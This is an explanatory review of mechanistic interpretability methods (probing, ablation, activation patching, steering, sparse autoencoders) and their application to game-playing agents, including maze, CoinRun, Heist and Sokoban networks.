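# How Trained Agents Turn Internal Representations into Specific Actions

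## What an action parameter is and how researchers trace one

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. It can be a program that plays a video game, a controller for a robot arm, or a language model that completes tasks with software tools. Its *policy* is the trained function that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over the possible actions. Engineers choose the shape of a neural network and a training procedure, and training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights. The resulting policy may work well even if its builders cannot explain why it took a particular action, such as turning left at a given corner. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that looks for such explanations in the network's internal numbers.

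An action usually has two parts. The *action type* is the kind of act, and the *action parameter* is the specific value that completes it. For an agent in a maze, the type is a step and the parameter is a direction, such as left. For a robot arm, the type might be a gripper movement and the parameter a displacement, such as two centimetres forward and one down. For a language model with access to a weather service, the type is the call to that service and the parameter is the argument, such as "Lisbon". The distinction matters little in the maze, where the agent has only four possible moves. It matters more in other settings, such as operating a computer screen, where an agent can be right to click but miss the button by forty pixels.

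### From observation to output

A *forward pass* is one run of a network from input to output. The input, whether pixels, joint angles or text, enters as lists of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from the previous ones. These intermediate numbers are called *activations*, whether taken singly or grouped into vectors. A *feature* is a property of the input or the task that the network represents in its activations. Features are often represented as directions, and a feature's value is higher the further the activation vector extends along its direction. The *output head* converts the last activations into an action.

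Language models and many recent robot policies are transformers, a type of network in which the activations form a *residual stream*, a running vector to which every layer adds its result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write one layer's update like this, leaving out a normalisation step:

x(next) = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x))

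The attention part moves information between positions in the input, for example from one word to another, and the feed-forward part transforms the information at each position. Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the earlier layers' contributions. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one contribution during a forward pass and let the rest of the computation continue.

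*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) examines the robot policy π0.5, which follows this route from end to end. Its observation consists of camera images, readings of the robot's joints and a written instruction. A model pretrained on images and text processes these inputs, and another module produces an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands.

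Output heads come in several formats:

| Output format | What the head produces | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among options | One score for each option | Game moves |
| Bell curve over a torque | A centre and a width, from which the agent draws a value | Simulated bodies |
| Numbered bins | The number of a small interval within the range of movement | Some robot policies |
| Digits written as text | A coordinate, spelled out piece by piece | Some screen agents |
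| Noise refined into motion | Random numbers, adjusted over several rounds into a movement | Other robot policies |

The output format limits what a researcher can measure. If the head scores a list of options, the researcher can measure the effect of an intervention inside the network as a change in one score. If it outputs a displacement, the researcher has to compare the movements with and without the intervention and decide how large a difference counts as an effect.

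An agent acts *without explicit deliberation* when it neither writes out reasoning beforehand nor uses a separate search procedure to try out moves and compare the results. A network that outputs its top-scoring move after a single forward pass meets this definition, while a chess program that examines thousands of continuations does not. The definition covers only what happens outside the network, so whether a forward pass can itself contain planning remains a question for experiments. Written reasoning does not settle what happened inside the network either. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that reading such text makes no direct use of the model's internals, and they cite several studies in which the text did not entirely match the process behind the decision.

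### One decision, worked through

Take an agent at a junction with two options, left and right. Suppose its activations contain a feature "target on the left" with the value 2 and a feature "wall on the left" with the value 1. The output head gives each option a raw score, or *logit*. Training has set the weights so that the target counts 1.5 in favour of left and the wall counts 2 against it:

logit(left) = 1.5 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 1

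The logit for right is 0. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total over all options b:

P(a) = exp(logit(a)) / Σ exp(logit(b))

For left, this gives 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 0.73. Only differences between logits matter, so adding ten to both would not change the probabilities.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train to read a property from activations. Here they would record the activations at a few thousand junctions, label each junction with the target's true position, and fit a linear formula that predicts the label. At this junction the probe would return 2, and it would still return 2 if the weight of 1.5 in the output head were zero and the target had no influence on the move. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes.

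*Ablation* removes part of the activations to see what behaviour depends on it. Setting the wall feature to zero raises the logit for left to 3 and its probability to 0.95. Setting the target feature to zero instead lowers the logit to −2 and the probability to 0.12. The result depends on the replacement value. Researchers often use a feature's average instead of zero, and if the wall feature averaged 0.5 across junctions, the probability of left would be 0.88.

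Ablation can also miss a feature that matters. If the network held two copies of the wall feature and a later layer used only the larger one, deleting one copy would change nothing. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of language model personas, found in a preliminary check that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to accompany. The paper's explanation is that several features carried the same information, and the model could also recover it from other words in the text.

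*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. Suppose that at a second junction the target lies to the right, so the target feature is −1, and there is no wall. Without patching, the agent would go left there with probability 0.18. Copying only the target value into the first run gives a logit of 1.5 × (−1) − 2 = −3.5, and the probability of going left drops from 0.73 to 0.03. Copying only the wall value instead raises it from 0.73 to 0.95, the same as the ablation, because the wall feature is zero when there is no wall. In a real network, zero may be a value that no input produces, so patching has the advantage of using a value that did occur.

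Patching experiments still need controls. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied an attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention layer, in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating a set of five heads led by this one damaged the model's answers to questions about clock times, and restoring the head's original activation at the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing that head alone. Quirke then patched the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition's answer by 1.209, but a control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head had therefore carried over something general about the prompt and nothing specific to addition.

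*Steering* means adding to chosen activations, or fixing them at a set level, to change behaviour without retraining. The usual form is r + αd, where r is the residual stream, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. In the maze, adding 2 to the target feature raises the logit for left to 4 and the probability of turning left to 0.98. Setting the wall feature to 4 lowers the logit to −5, and the agent almost always turns right even though the target is still on its left.

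### Sparse autoencoders

The example assumed that researchers already knew which features to look for and where to find them. In practice, a feature seldom corresponds to a single neuron. If the two maze features lay along diagonal directions in a pair of neurons, the neurons' activations at the first junction could be 0.71 and 2.12, and neither number alone would give the value of either feature. With two features and two neurons, a simple rotation would separate them, but networks appear to represent many more features than they have neurons by storing them along directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition.

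A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained separately, that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer list of feature values a, typically 16 to 128 times as long according to Zhang and colleagues. Its decoder rebuilds x as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its value in a. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The left-hand term punishes errors in the rebuilding. The right-hand term punishes large totals in a, which pushes most of its entries to zero. Given 0.71 and 2.12, a successful SAE would return 2 for "target on the left", 1 for "wall on the left" and zero for thousands of other entries. It would not supply the names. Researchers look at the inputs that activate an entry, guess what it stands for and then have to test the guess.

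The rebuilding loses information, sometimes a lot of it. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that ran GPT-4 on the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model's language performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The features an SAE finds also depend on the text it was trained on. For example, SAEs trained on general web text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had one.

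### Readable, steerable and used

Researchers can use these tools to support three different claims about a feature. A feature is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the activations. It is *steerable* if changing it changes the action. It is *used* if the network depends on it to choose the action on ordinary inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a position paper, describes what steering finds as a control handle and holds that further evidence is needed to show that the handle is a variable in the model's own computation.

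A probe can read a feature, and steering that feature can change the probability of an action, even if the agent doesn't normally use it. Suppose the maze agent has a third feature, floor brightness, which ranges from 0 to 2 in every maze it encounters and is 1 at this junction. A unit in a later layer adds 3 × max(0, brightness − 5) to the logit for left. A probe reads the brightness easily, and steering it to 6 adds 3 to the logit, raising the probability of left from 0.73 to 0.98. But the unit never activates in a real maze, and ablating the brightness leaves the probability unchanged at 0.73.

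Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found something close to this in Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. Earlier researchers had identified an SAE feature that tends to be active when a question names a person, film, city or song the model knows nothing about. Che and Li first confirmed the published results. The feature separated known from unknown names with a score of 0.745, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they steered strongly along the feature, the model declined to answer 79% of questions about unknown names, up from 33%.

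Che and Li then set the feature, at the name itself, to a value near the top of its natural range. The share of declined questions changed by 1.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting the feature at the same spot to a value far beyond any it reaches on ordinary questions raised the share by 12 points. They also swapped the feature's value between matched questions. Copying the value from a question about an unknown name into one about a known name reproduced 12% of the natural difference in behaviour, and the reverse swap removed 7%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. Their remaining test damages the model at an early layer and checks how much behaviour returns when the feature alone is restored later. They did not run this test on this feature, so the 7% is a lower bound on how much the model uses it, and its role could be larger.

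The same tests gave positive results in a small model, Pythia-70M, where Che and Li studied 147 SAE features that together track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Swapping the features' values reproduced or removed about 95% of the model's preference for the matching verb form, and restoring them after upstream damage reversed 88% of the change the damage had caused. The weak result for the unknown-name feature is therefore harder to blame on the method.

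Even natural values can mislead. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li tested a direction obtained by subtracting the average activation for known names from the average for unknown ones. Copying in its natural value from an unknown-name question reproduced 89% of the difference in behaviour, but removing the direction from unknown-name questions eliminated only 7%. The direction is therefore nearly sufficient to produce the behaviour but barely necessary at that location, perhaps because later layers compensate for its removal.

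*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how a search for features can go wrong even when every intervention works. For example, a copy of a language model could have one extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A search method that looks for any direction with the desired effect can pick the diagonal between the two. Patching along that diagonal reads gender from the extra neuron and writes it into the verb direction, so the experiment seems to show that the model picks verb forms by gender.

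Sutter and colleagues ran such a search on a real model, Pythia-1B, and found patches that changed the verb's number according to the subject's gender. They also tested an earlier proposal that Llama 3.1 8B has a feature for carrying a one from the units to the tens, as in 27 + 64. They found a two-dimensional part of the activations where patches moved the tens digit up or down as a carry would. Deleting that part lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left it at 99.1%. They add that other components may compensate for a deletion, so a drop this small is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the deleted part.

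Researchers have known about this trap for some years but disagree about how serious it is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) demonstrated it with three neurons: the first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, the second is connected to the output but normally inactive, and the third determines the output. Patching along the diagonal of the first two has the same effect as patching the third. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points to two results from the earlier paper's test on a language model. Patching one misleading direction in a feed-forward layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer scored −8% on the same measure. One direction should not normally have a larger effect than the layer that contains it. Other researchers replied that directions a network uses can overlap with directions the next layer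 ignores, so the overlap alone does not make a result false. That is a fair point about geometry, but it does not explain a gap this large.

Features that can be read from a model can also fail to steer it. Quirke trained a direction that clearly separated addition from subtraction inside longer sums in Qwen, then added it while the model was answering. In 32 trials each way, the model never gave the other operation's answer. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that dropping directions that predict a concept but have no causal effect improved median steering by 29% while lowering detection accuracy by only 3%, so probes evidently pick up much that is useless for control. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes directions that change a language model's output even though the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to mid-network activations,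 cannot decode them.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found a feature in π0.5 that they could read but could not use to steer the robot. They trained a linear probe to estimate how much of a task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and it explained 95% of the variation. When they changed the instruction from one object to another but kept the images the same, the estimate barely moved, so it probably depended on the scene and not the goal. A second probe, trained with swapped instructions, did respond to them but explained only 33% of the variation. The researchers then shifted the activations in the first layer so that the original probe would show another fifth of the task as done. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's commands did not become more like those from further along in the task. The steering test covered five demonstrations and one direction in one layer.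 It shows that this direction does not control the robot's movements, but not whether π0.5 tracks progress in some other form.

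## Game agents that head for a location

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze in a simple computer game where the prize is a piece of cheese. They found that changing a single activation could send the mouse to a different part of the maze. This is an early result on a small network of 3.5 million weights. Later studies have explained some of what happens around that activation, but researchers still dispute whether the activation amounts to a goal.

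### Cheese near the top right corner

Di Langosco et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The mouse earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. The network trained on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, all with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

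At every step, the network receives an image of the whole maze and produces 15 logits. The mouse can only move in four directions or stay put, but Di Langosco et al. used one output format for several games, so many outputs are duplicates. Seven of the 15 keep the mouse in place. To get the probability of a direction, researchers add the probabilities of all the outputs that produce it. The network has no memory and runs no search, so it computes each move in one forward pass.

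When the cheese lies outside its usual block, the mouse sometimes fetches it, sometimes walks to the top right instead, and in a few mazes does neither. Di Langosco et al. call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the corner usually start out the same and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. In 5,239 episodes with such a square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, and the most useful of the three was the distance from the cheese to the corner. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when it was closer to the corner, where it had been during training.

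Mini and colleagues also concluded that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is close in a straight line, even if the path to it is long. The evidence for this is weak. Leaving the straight-line distance out of the formula lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and in four of the thirteen networks they compared, the coefficient for that distance was zero or had the opposite sign.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

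The maze network is convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a *channel*, a grid of activations that show how strongly the filter responds at each position. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions, or 32,768 activations.

An earlier blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), describes how the team found the important channels. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and looked through the channels that differed. Channel 55 had positive values at the cheese and negative values elsewhere. When they set the channel to zero, the mouse became slightly less likely to go for the cheese but otherwise behaved as before. They picked out eleven channels by eye whose activations moved when the cheese moved.

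Mini and colleagues tested the eleven channels by replacing their activations with those from other mazes. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, these replacements changed the most probable move at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the activations came from mazes with the cheese in a different place.

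A further control compared these channels with eleven random ones, this time averaging the change in move probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels have more effect when the cheese's position differs. But they also have more effect than the random channels when the position is the same, which wouldn't happen if they carried only position. The team admitted that the results were weaker than expected and suggested that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the moves.

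### Sending the mouse elsewhere

To retarget the mouse, Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze, found the matching position in channel 55 and set that activation to +5.5. They left the other 32,767 activations unchanged and let the forward pass finish. In many mazes, the mouse then walked to the chosen area instead of the cheese. They chose 5.5 after trying a range of strengths on a single maze.

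The normalised path probability measures success as a kind of average probability per step. For a path of n steps, it is the nth root of the product of the probabilities of the n correct moves. On 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all possible targets. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695.

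On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means the mouse has a 1.3% chance (0.647¹⁰) of walking the whole way without a wasted move, and a score of 0.695 means a 2.6% chance. The scores don't measure how often the mouse arrives. It can still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, so its arrival rate is higher than these percentages.

Scores fell as the target moved away from the path between the mouse's starting point at the bottom left and the top right corner, partly because the network rarely visits those areas even without the edit. The edit still raised the score above the unedited network's at every distance from the path. In reply to a reader of the blog post, one of the team guessed that in the largest mazes the edit worked about 50% of the time for targets in the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but stressed that they had not run the statistics.

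Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese besides the eleven channels.

### CoinRun: which objects count for what

Three years earlier, another group studied a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The network outputs a score for each move and a *value*, an estimate of the chance of finishing the level. The group wanted to know how much each object in the picture contributes to these outputs.

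*Attribution* divides an output among the activations that led to it. In the junction example this is easy, because the logit for left is a plain sum: the target contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 and the wall contributes −2. A real network is not a plain sum, and the effect of one activation can depend on the others. The CoinRun researchers therefore raised all the activations in a layer gradually from zero to their actual values a and averaged the output's sensitivity to each activation along the way:

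attribution of activation i = aᵢ × average of ∂F/∂aᵢ from 0 to a

Here F is the output as a function of the layer's activations. The attributions add up to F(a) − F(0), so they account for all of the output except its baseline, F(0). The researchers then grouped channels that tended to contribute together, and the groups corresponded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

F can be the logit of a particular move, such as jumping, and then the method gives each object's contribution to that logit. Most of the published analysis used the value instead, which can change without affecting the agent's actions. In one frame, the network misidentified its own crouching character as a buzzsaw and the value dropped from 94% to 85%, but the error was too brief to affect what the character did.

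The researchers' editing experiment is better evidence about actions. They changed the weights of the following layer so that it no longer received anything along the buzzsaw direction, then tested the edited network on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures barely changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised the failures they caused from 0.16% to 4.69%. So the network uses these features to choose its moves. It also has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because the unedited network failed more often, on 32.2% of levels, when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible.

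Interpretable features like these may depend on varied training. Two of the researchers rated the features of networks trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they judged 20% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the group called its explanation for the difference highly unproven. The maze network was also trained on 100,000 levels, which may partly explain why its cheese channels are easy to interpret.

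### Heist: choosing among several targets

The maze network has one object to reach. In Heist, a game from the same collection, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. In a recent project to extend the maze study, researchers trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, to play Heist. They then removed all the locks and put each object in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze. The agent could have gone straight for the gem, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

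The researchers placed each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor. The same channels responded to all four, at different average levels. As the agent walked towards the object, the levels rose and fell almost in parallel, with correlations above 0.93. Sparse autoencoders trained on two of the layers showed the same pattern, which makes it less likely that each channel was a mixture of several object detectors.

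Shifting the activation level changed the agent's target, as it should if the level matters. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made the agent take the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. The researchers explain the green result by saying that raising every activation resembles a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. In a normal game, areas that still contain something to collect have strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero as the agent collects things. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode.

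The explanation doesn't cover the red key, as the researchers acknowledge. It also fits other layers poorly. In the second layer, for example, the best shift for selecting the red key was upwards by 0.3. Nobody could have used the explanation to predict which shift would select which key.

Setting activations to zero gives firmer evidence. When the researchers did this in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. The effect held when they shuffled the objects, so it depended on the place rather than the object. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce it, and zero is within the normal range of these activations. A negative value seems to mark a place with something left to do, and zero a place that is finished. At one point the researchers describe the negative values as suppressing future targets, but in that case zeroing them should attract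 the agent rather than repel it.

### From the location to the move

None of these edits shows how the network turns a marked location into a move such as "left" or "up". The correct move depends on the walls, and the mouse may have to go right to reach cheese directly to its left. Somewhere between the cheese channels and the output, the network has to combine the target's location with the layout of the maze.

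Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at the early layers of the maze network and found no single channel that was active only at the cheese. But when they grouped positions by their values across all the first layer's channels, the cheese stood out. Information about the cheese's location is therefore present from the first layer, and by the middle of the network it is concentrated in a few channels.

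*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) describes channels in the last convolutional layer that correspond to moves, such as "go up" or "go right". Different channels can favour different moves at the same time. According to the post, the mouse heads for the cheese or the top-right corner, whichever the channels favour more strongly overall. When the cheese is in the usual block, these channels favour moves towards it, but when it is elsewhere they often favour moves towards the top right instead.

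The middle of the process is still mostly unexplained. A convolutional layer only passes information between neighbouring positions, and the layers that connect everything to everything come at the very end, so information about distant cheese can only spread across the grid layer by layer or through those last layers. The maze researchers also found that replacing all of channel 55's negative values hardly affected retargeting, so the positive value at the target accounts for most of the effect. But they wrote in their blog post that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the channels.

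Trim and Grayston suggest that an early layer may begin to spread "mouse goes right" down one corridor and "mouse goes up" along another. They base this guess on coloured pictures of the activations, and they found no clear interpretation when they examined the layer with channel 55 in the same way. For a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives a much fuller account, based on channels that represent directions of movement.

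Probes in the Heist network give a rough picture of where it represents its target and its direction of movement. Their accuracy in identifying the current target fell from 99.3% in the fourth convolutional layer to 76.8% in the second-to-last layer. Accuracy for the direction of movement rose from 63.6% to 67.3% between the same two layers, a small gain for what the researchers call a navigation stage. Direction accuracy then fell to 21.1% in the final layer, no better than chance, which is strange if that layer supplies the scores for the moves.

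### Is the location signal a goal?

Channel 55 meets all three standards for a feature, at least modestly. Researchers can read the cheese's position from it and steer the mouse with it, and the patching results indicate that the network uses it on ordinary mazes. Mini and colleagues went further and called the channels goal representations. A commenter on the blog post objected that the channel might only encode where the agent believes the cheese to be. An agent that wants cheese will go to the wrong place if it is misled about the cheese's location, even though its goal hasn't changed.

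The team replied that they used "motivation" to mean the whole chain of computation that draws the mouse to a place, which is the cheese's location whenever there is cheese. They argued that any motivation must come down to simple operations that don't look like wanting, and that changing the supposed location of the cheese changes one of those operations. They added that different cheese channels seemed to feed computations that favour the cheese under different conditions.

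The experiments fit the commenter's description of channel 55 better than they fit the definition, although the definition is reasonable. The retargeted mouse sometimes ignores the edited location, just as the normal mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. The mechanism that selects between cheese and corner therefore seems to lie elsewhere, and the edit only changes the options.

The team's other main intervention also looks like a change in perception. They took the difference between activations with and without cheese and subtracted it at every step, and the mouse mostly stopped going for the cheese. Adding the difference had no effect. Adding it should have made the mouse keener if it represented the strength of a desire, but not if it represented seeing the cheese, which the mouse already did. The subtraction worked in other mazes only when their cheese was within about two squares of the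 original position. But in some mazes the result differed from actually removing the cheese, so this account isn't complete either.

The Heist results come closer to showing a signal for the agent's goal, because shifting activations uniformly changed which key the agent pursued while the image stayed the same. But the shifts pushed the activations outside their normal range and may not work through the network's usual way of choosing.

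If an agent does have a goal, that goal may be a feature of the object it reaches rather than the object itself. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Its behaviour is directed at cheese, but nothing inside it represents cheese as such. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar when they trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze game. The agents had learned to detect the goal object through one colour channel of the image, and chance determined which channel. In the mazes of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the goal might be a red cross, and an agent that seeks anything red would earn the same reward as one that seeks red crosses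 until another red object appeared.

Behaviour in new mazes can separate some of these possibilities, but a wrong goal and a wrong belief can produce the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore probes language-model agents for their internal map of the surroundings and judges their moves against that map instead of the true one. The maze network would allow a similar check. If channel 55 still marks the cheese when the mouse walks past it, the network has detected the cheese.

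Steering experiments alone can't show which goal an agent has learned, because researchers can also steer an agent towards something it never learned to pursue. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a small agent trained only to reach a goal square, with two routes available. It compares steering methods meant to make the agent prefer one route, a preference that training did not aim to produce. Success would show that changing the activations can change the route, but not that the agent had a route as its goal.

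Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In support, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against the maze study, in which researchers changed activations inside a single network and observed the effects. Their argument that different descriptions of a goal can fit the same behavior is harder to answer. "Go to the cheese", "go to the yellow thing" and "go where channel 55 is positive" all predict the same path in an ordinary maze, and setting an activation to 5.5 moves the mouse whichever description is right.

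## Planning inside networks that play Sokoban and chess

In a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have found channels that represent a route to follow, whereas the cheese channels of the maze network represent a destination. The researchers have also traced most of the computation that leads from the board to the next move.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a target. The levels discussed here mostly have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck permanently. Whether a push is good can therefore depend on what has to happen dozens of moves later.

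### A network with three ticks per move

The network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Like the maze network, it is convolutional, and its channels are grids that line up with the board. Each of its three layers also has a memory, made up of 32 channels of stored values that the layer updates from the previous ones. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, which makes nine layer updates. Each run through the layers is called a *tick*. The memory carries over to the next move.

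The agent learned by trial and error, without a planning procedure or a simulator in which to try out moves. In the usual setup, it earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and it loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Still, the trained network resembles a planner in that its solve rate rises by 4.7% if researchers feed it the first image ten times before it has to move. Extra time could help for reasons other than planning, so two groups looked inside the network.

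### Routes that a probe can read

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the agent's memory contains its future moves. They defined two concepts for every square of the board: the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either can also have the value "never". Both depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could assign the labels only after an episode ended.

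Each probe predicted a square's label from the 32 memory activations at that square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the activations of neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores its information about a square at that square.

When drawn as arrows on the board, the probes' outputs mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. In some levels, a longer route replaced an early one that was impossible. Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks per episode. Over those ticks, the probes became better at predicting what the agent would later do.

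To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. The agent normally takes the short one. They steered it toward the long one by adding the probes' weight vectors, of which there is one for each possible label, to its memory. At every step, they added the "never" vector along the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken that turn. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

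| Layer edited | Agent's own route, probe vectors | Agent's own route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of about the same length as the real ones worked surprisingly often. Their success varied widely between random sets, with standard deviations of over 30 points for the agent's route. Disturbing the short route is evidently sometimes enough to divert the agent. The gap between the columns is still large, and the agent had to complete most of the long route itself, since the researchers had marked only its beginning.

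### One channel, one direction

A probe mixes all 32 channels of a layer, so it can't show which of them matter. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines the channels one by one in another DRC, which receives the board as a coloured image and was trained for 2 billion steps instead of 250 million. Many channels stand for a single direction. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box there will move right. The researchers call these *path channels*, and together they give the direction of movement at each square on the route.

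Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover steps further ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over, and then the value passes to a short-term channel.

The network builds the map with its convolutional filters, or *kernels*. First, some kernels respond to the picture and activate a few squares next to each box and target. Then *plan-extension kernels* lengthen these fragments one square at a time. If "box right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right. A backward kernel works from the target, activating "box right" at the square from which a box would arrive, then at the one before that.

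Other kernels turn the route by passing activity from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "box right" to "box down". Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

Without negative contributions at targets, boxes and walls, the plan-extension kernels would extend a route past its target or through a wall. At a target, these contributions cancel the activity that spills over from the neighbouring square, so the route ends there. At a wall, they make the total negative, and the kernels then spread the negative values back along the route.

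The Sokoban network in effect backtracks when a route it is planning reaches a dead end. On one 20-by-20 level, the route extending back from the target went straight at a fork, turned at a wall and reached a dead end at another wall. Negative values then spread back from the dead end and weakened that branch until the route took the other direction at the fork and connected with the route extending from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the dead end to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

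They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels where a planned step next to a negative square had lost over half its activation. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values having other uses in the short-term channels, such as choosing between directions.

### Winner takes all

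A box may have two workable routes, one starting down and the other right, and then both directions are active at its square. Kernels between the short-term channels settle the conflict. Each direction strengthens itself and subtracts from the other three, and a squashing function keeps the results between 0 and 1. In a simplified version with invented weights, the rule for each direction could be:

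new value = σ(8 × own value − 6 × sum of the other three)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to 0 for very negative z and close to 1 for large z. Suppose down starts at 0.6, right at 0.5, and up and left at 0.1 each. Down gets 8 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.7 = 0.6, and σ turns this into 0.65. Right gets 8 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.8 = −0.8, which becomes 0.31. Repeating the rule gives:

| Direction | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
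|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Down | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Left | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

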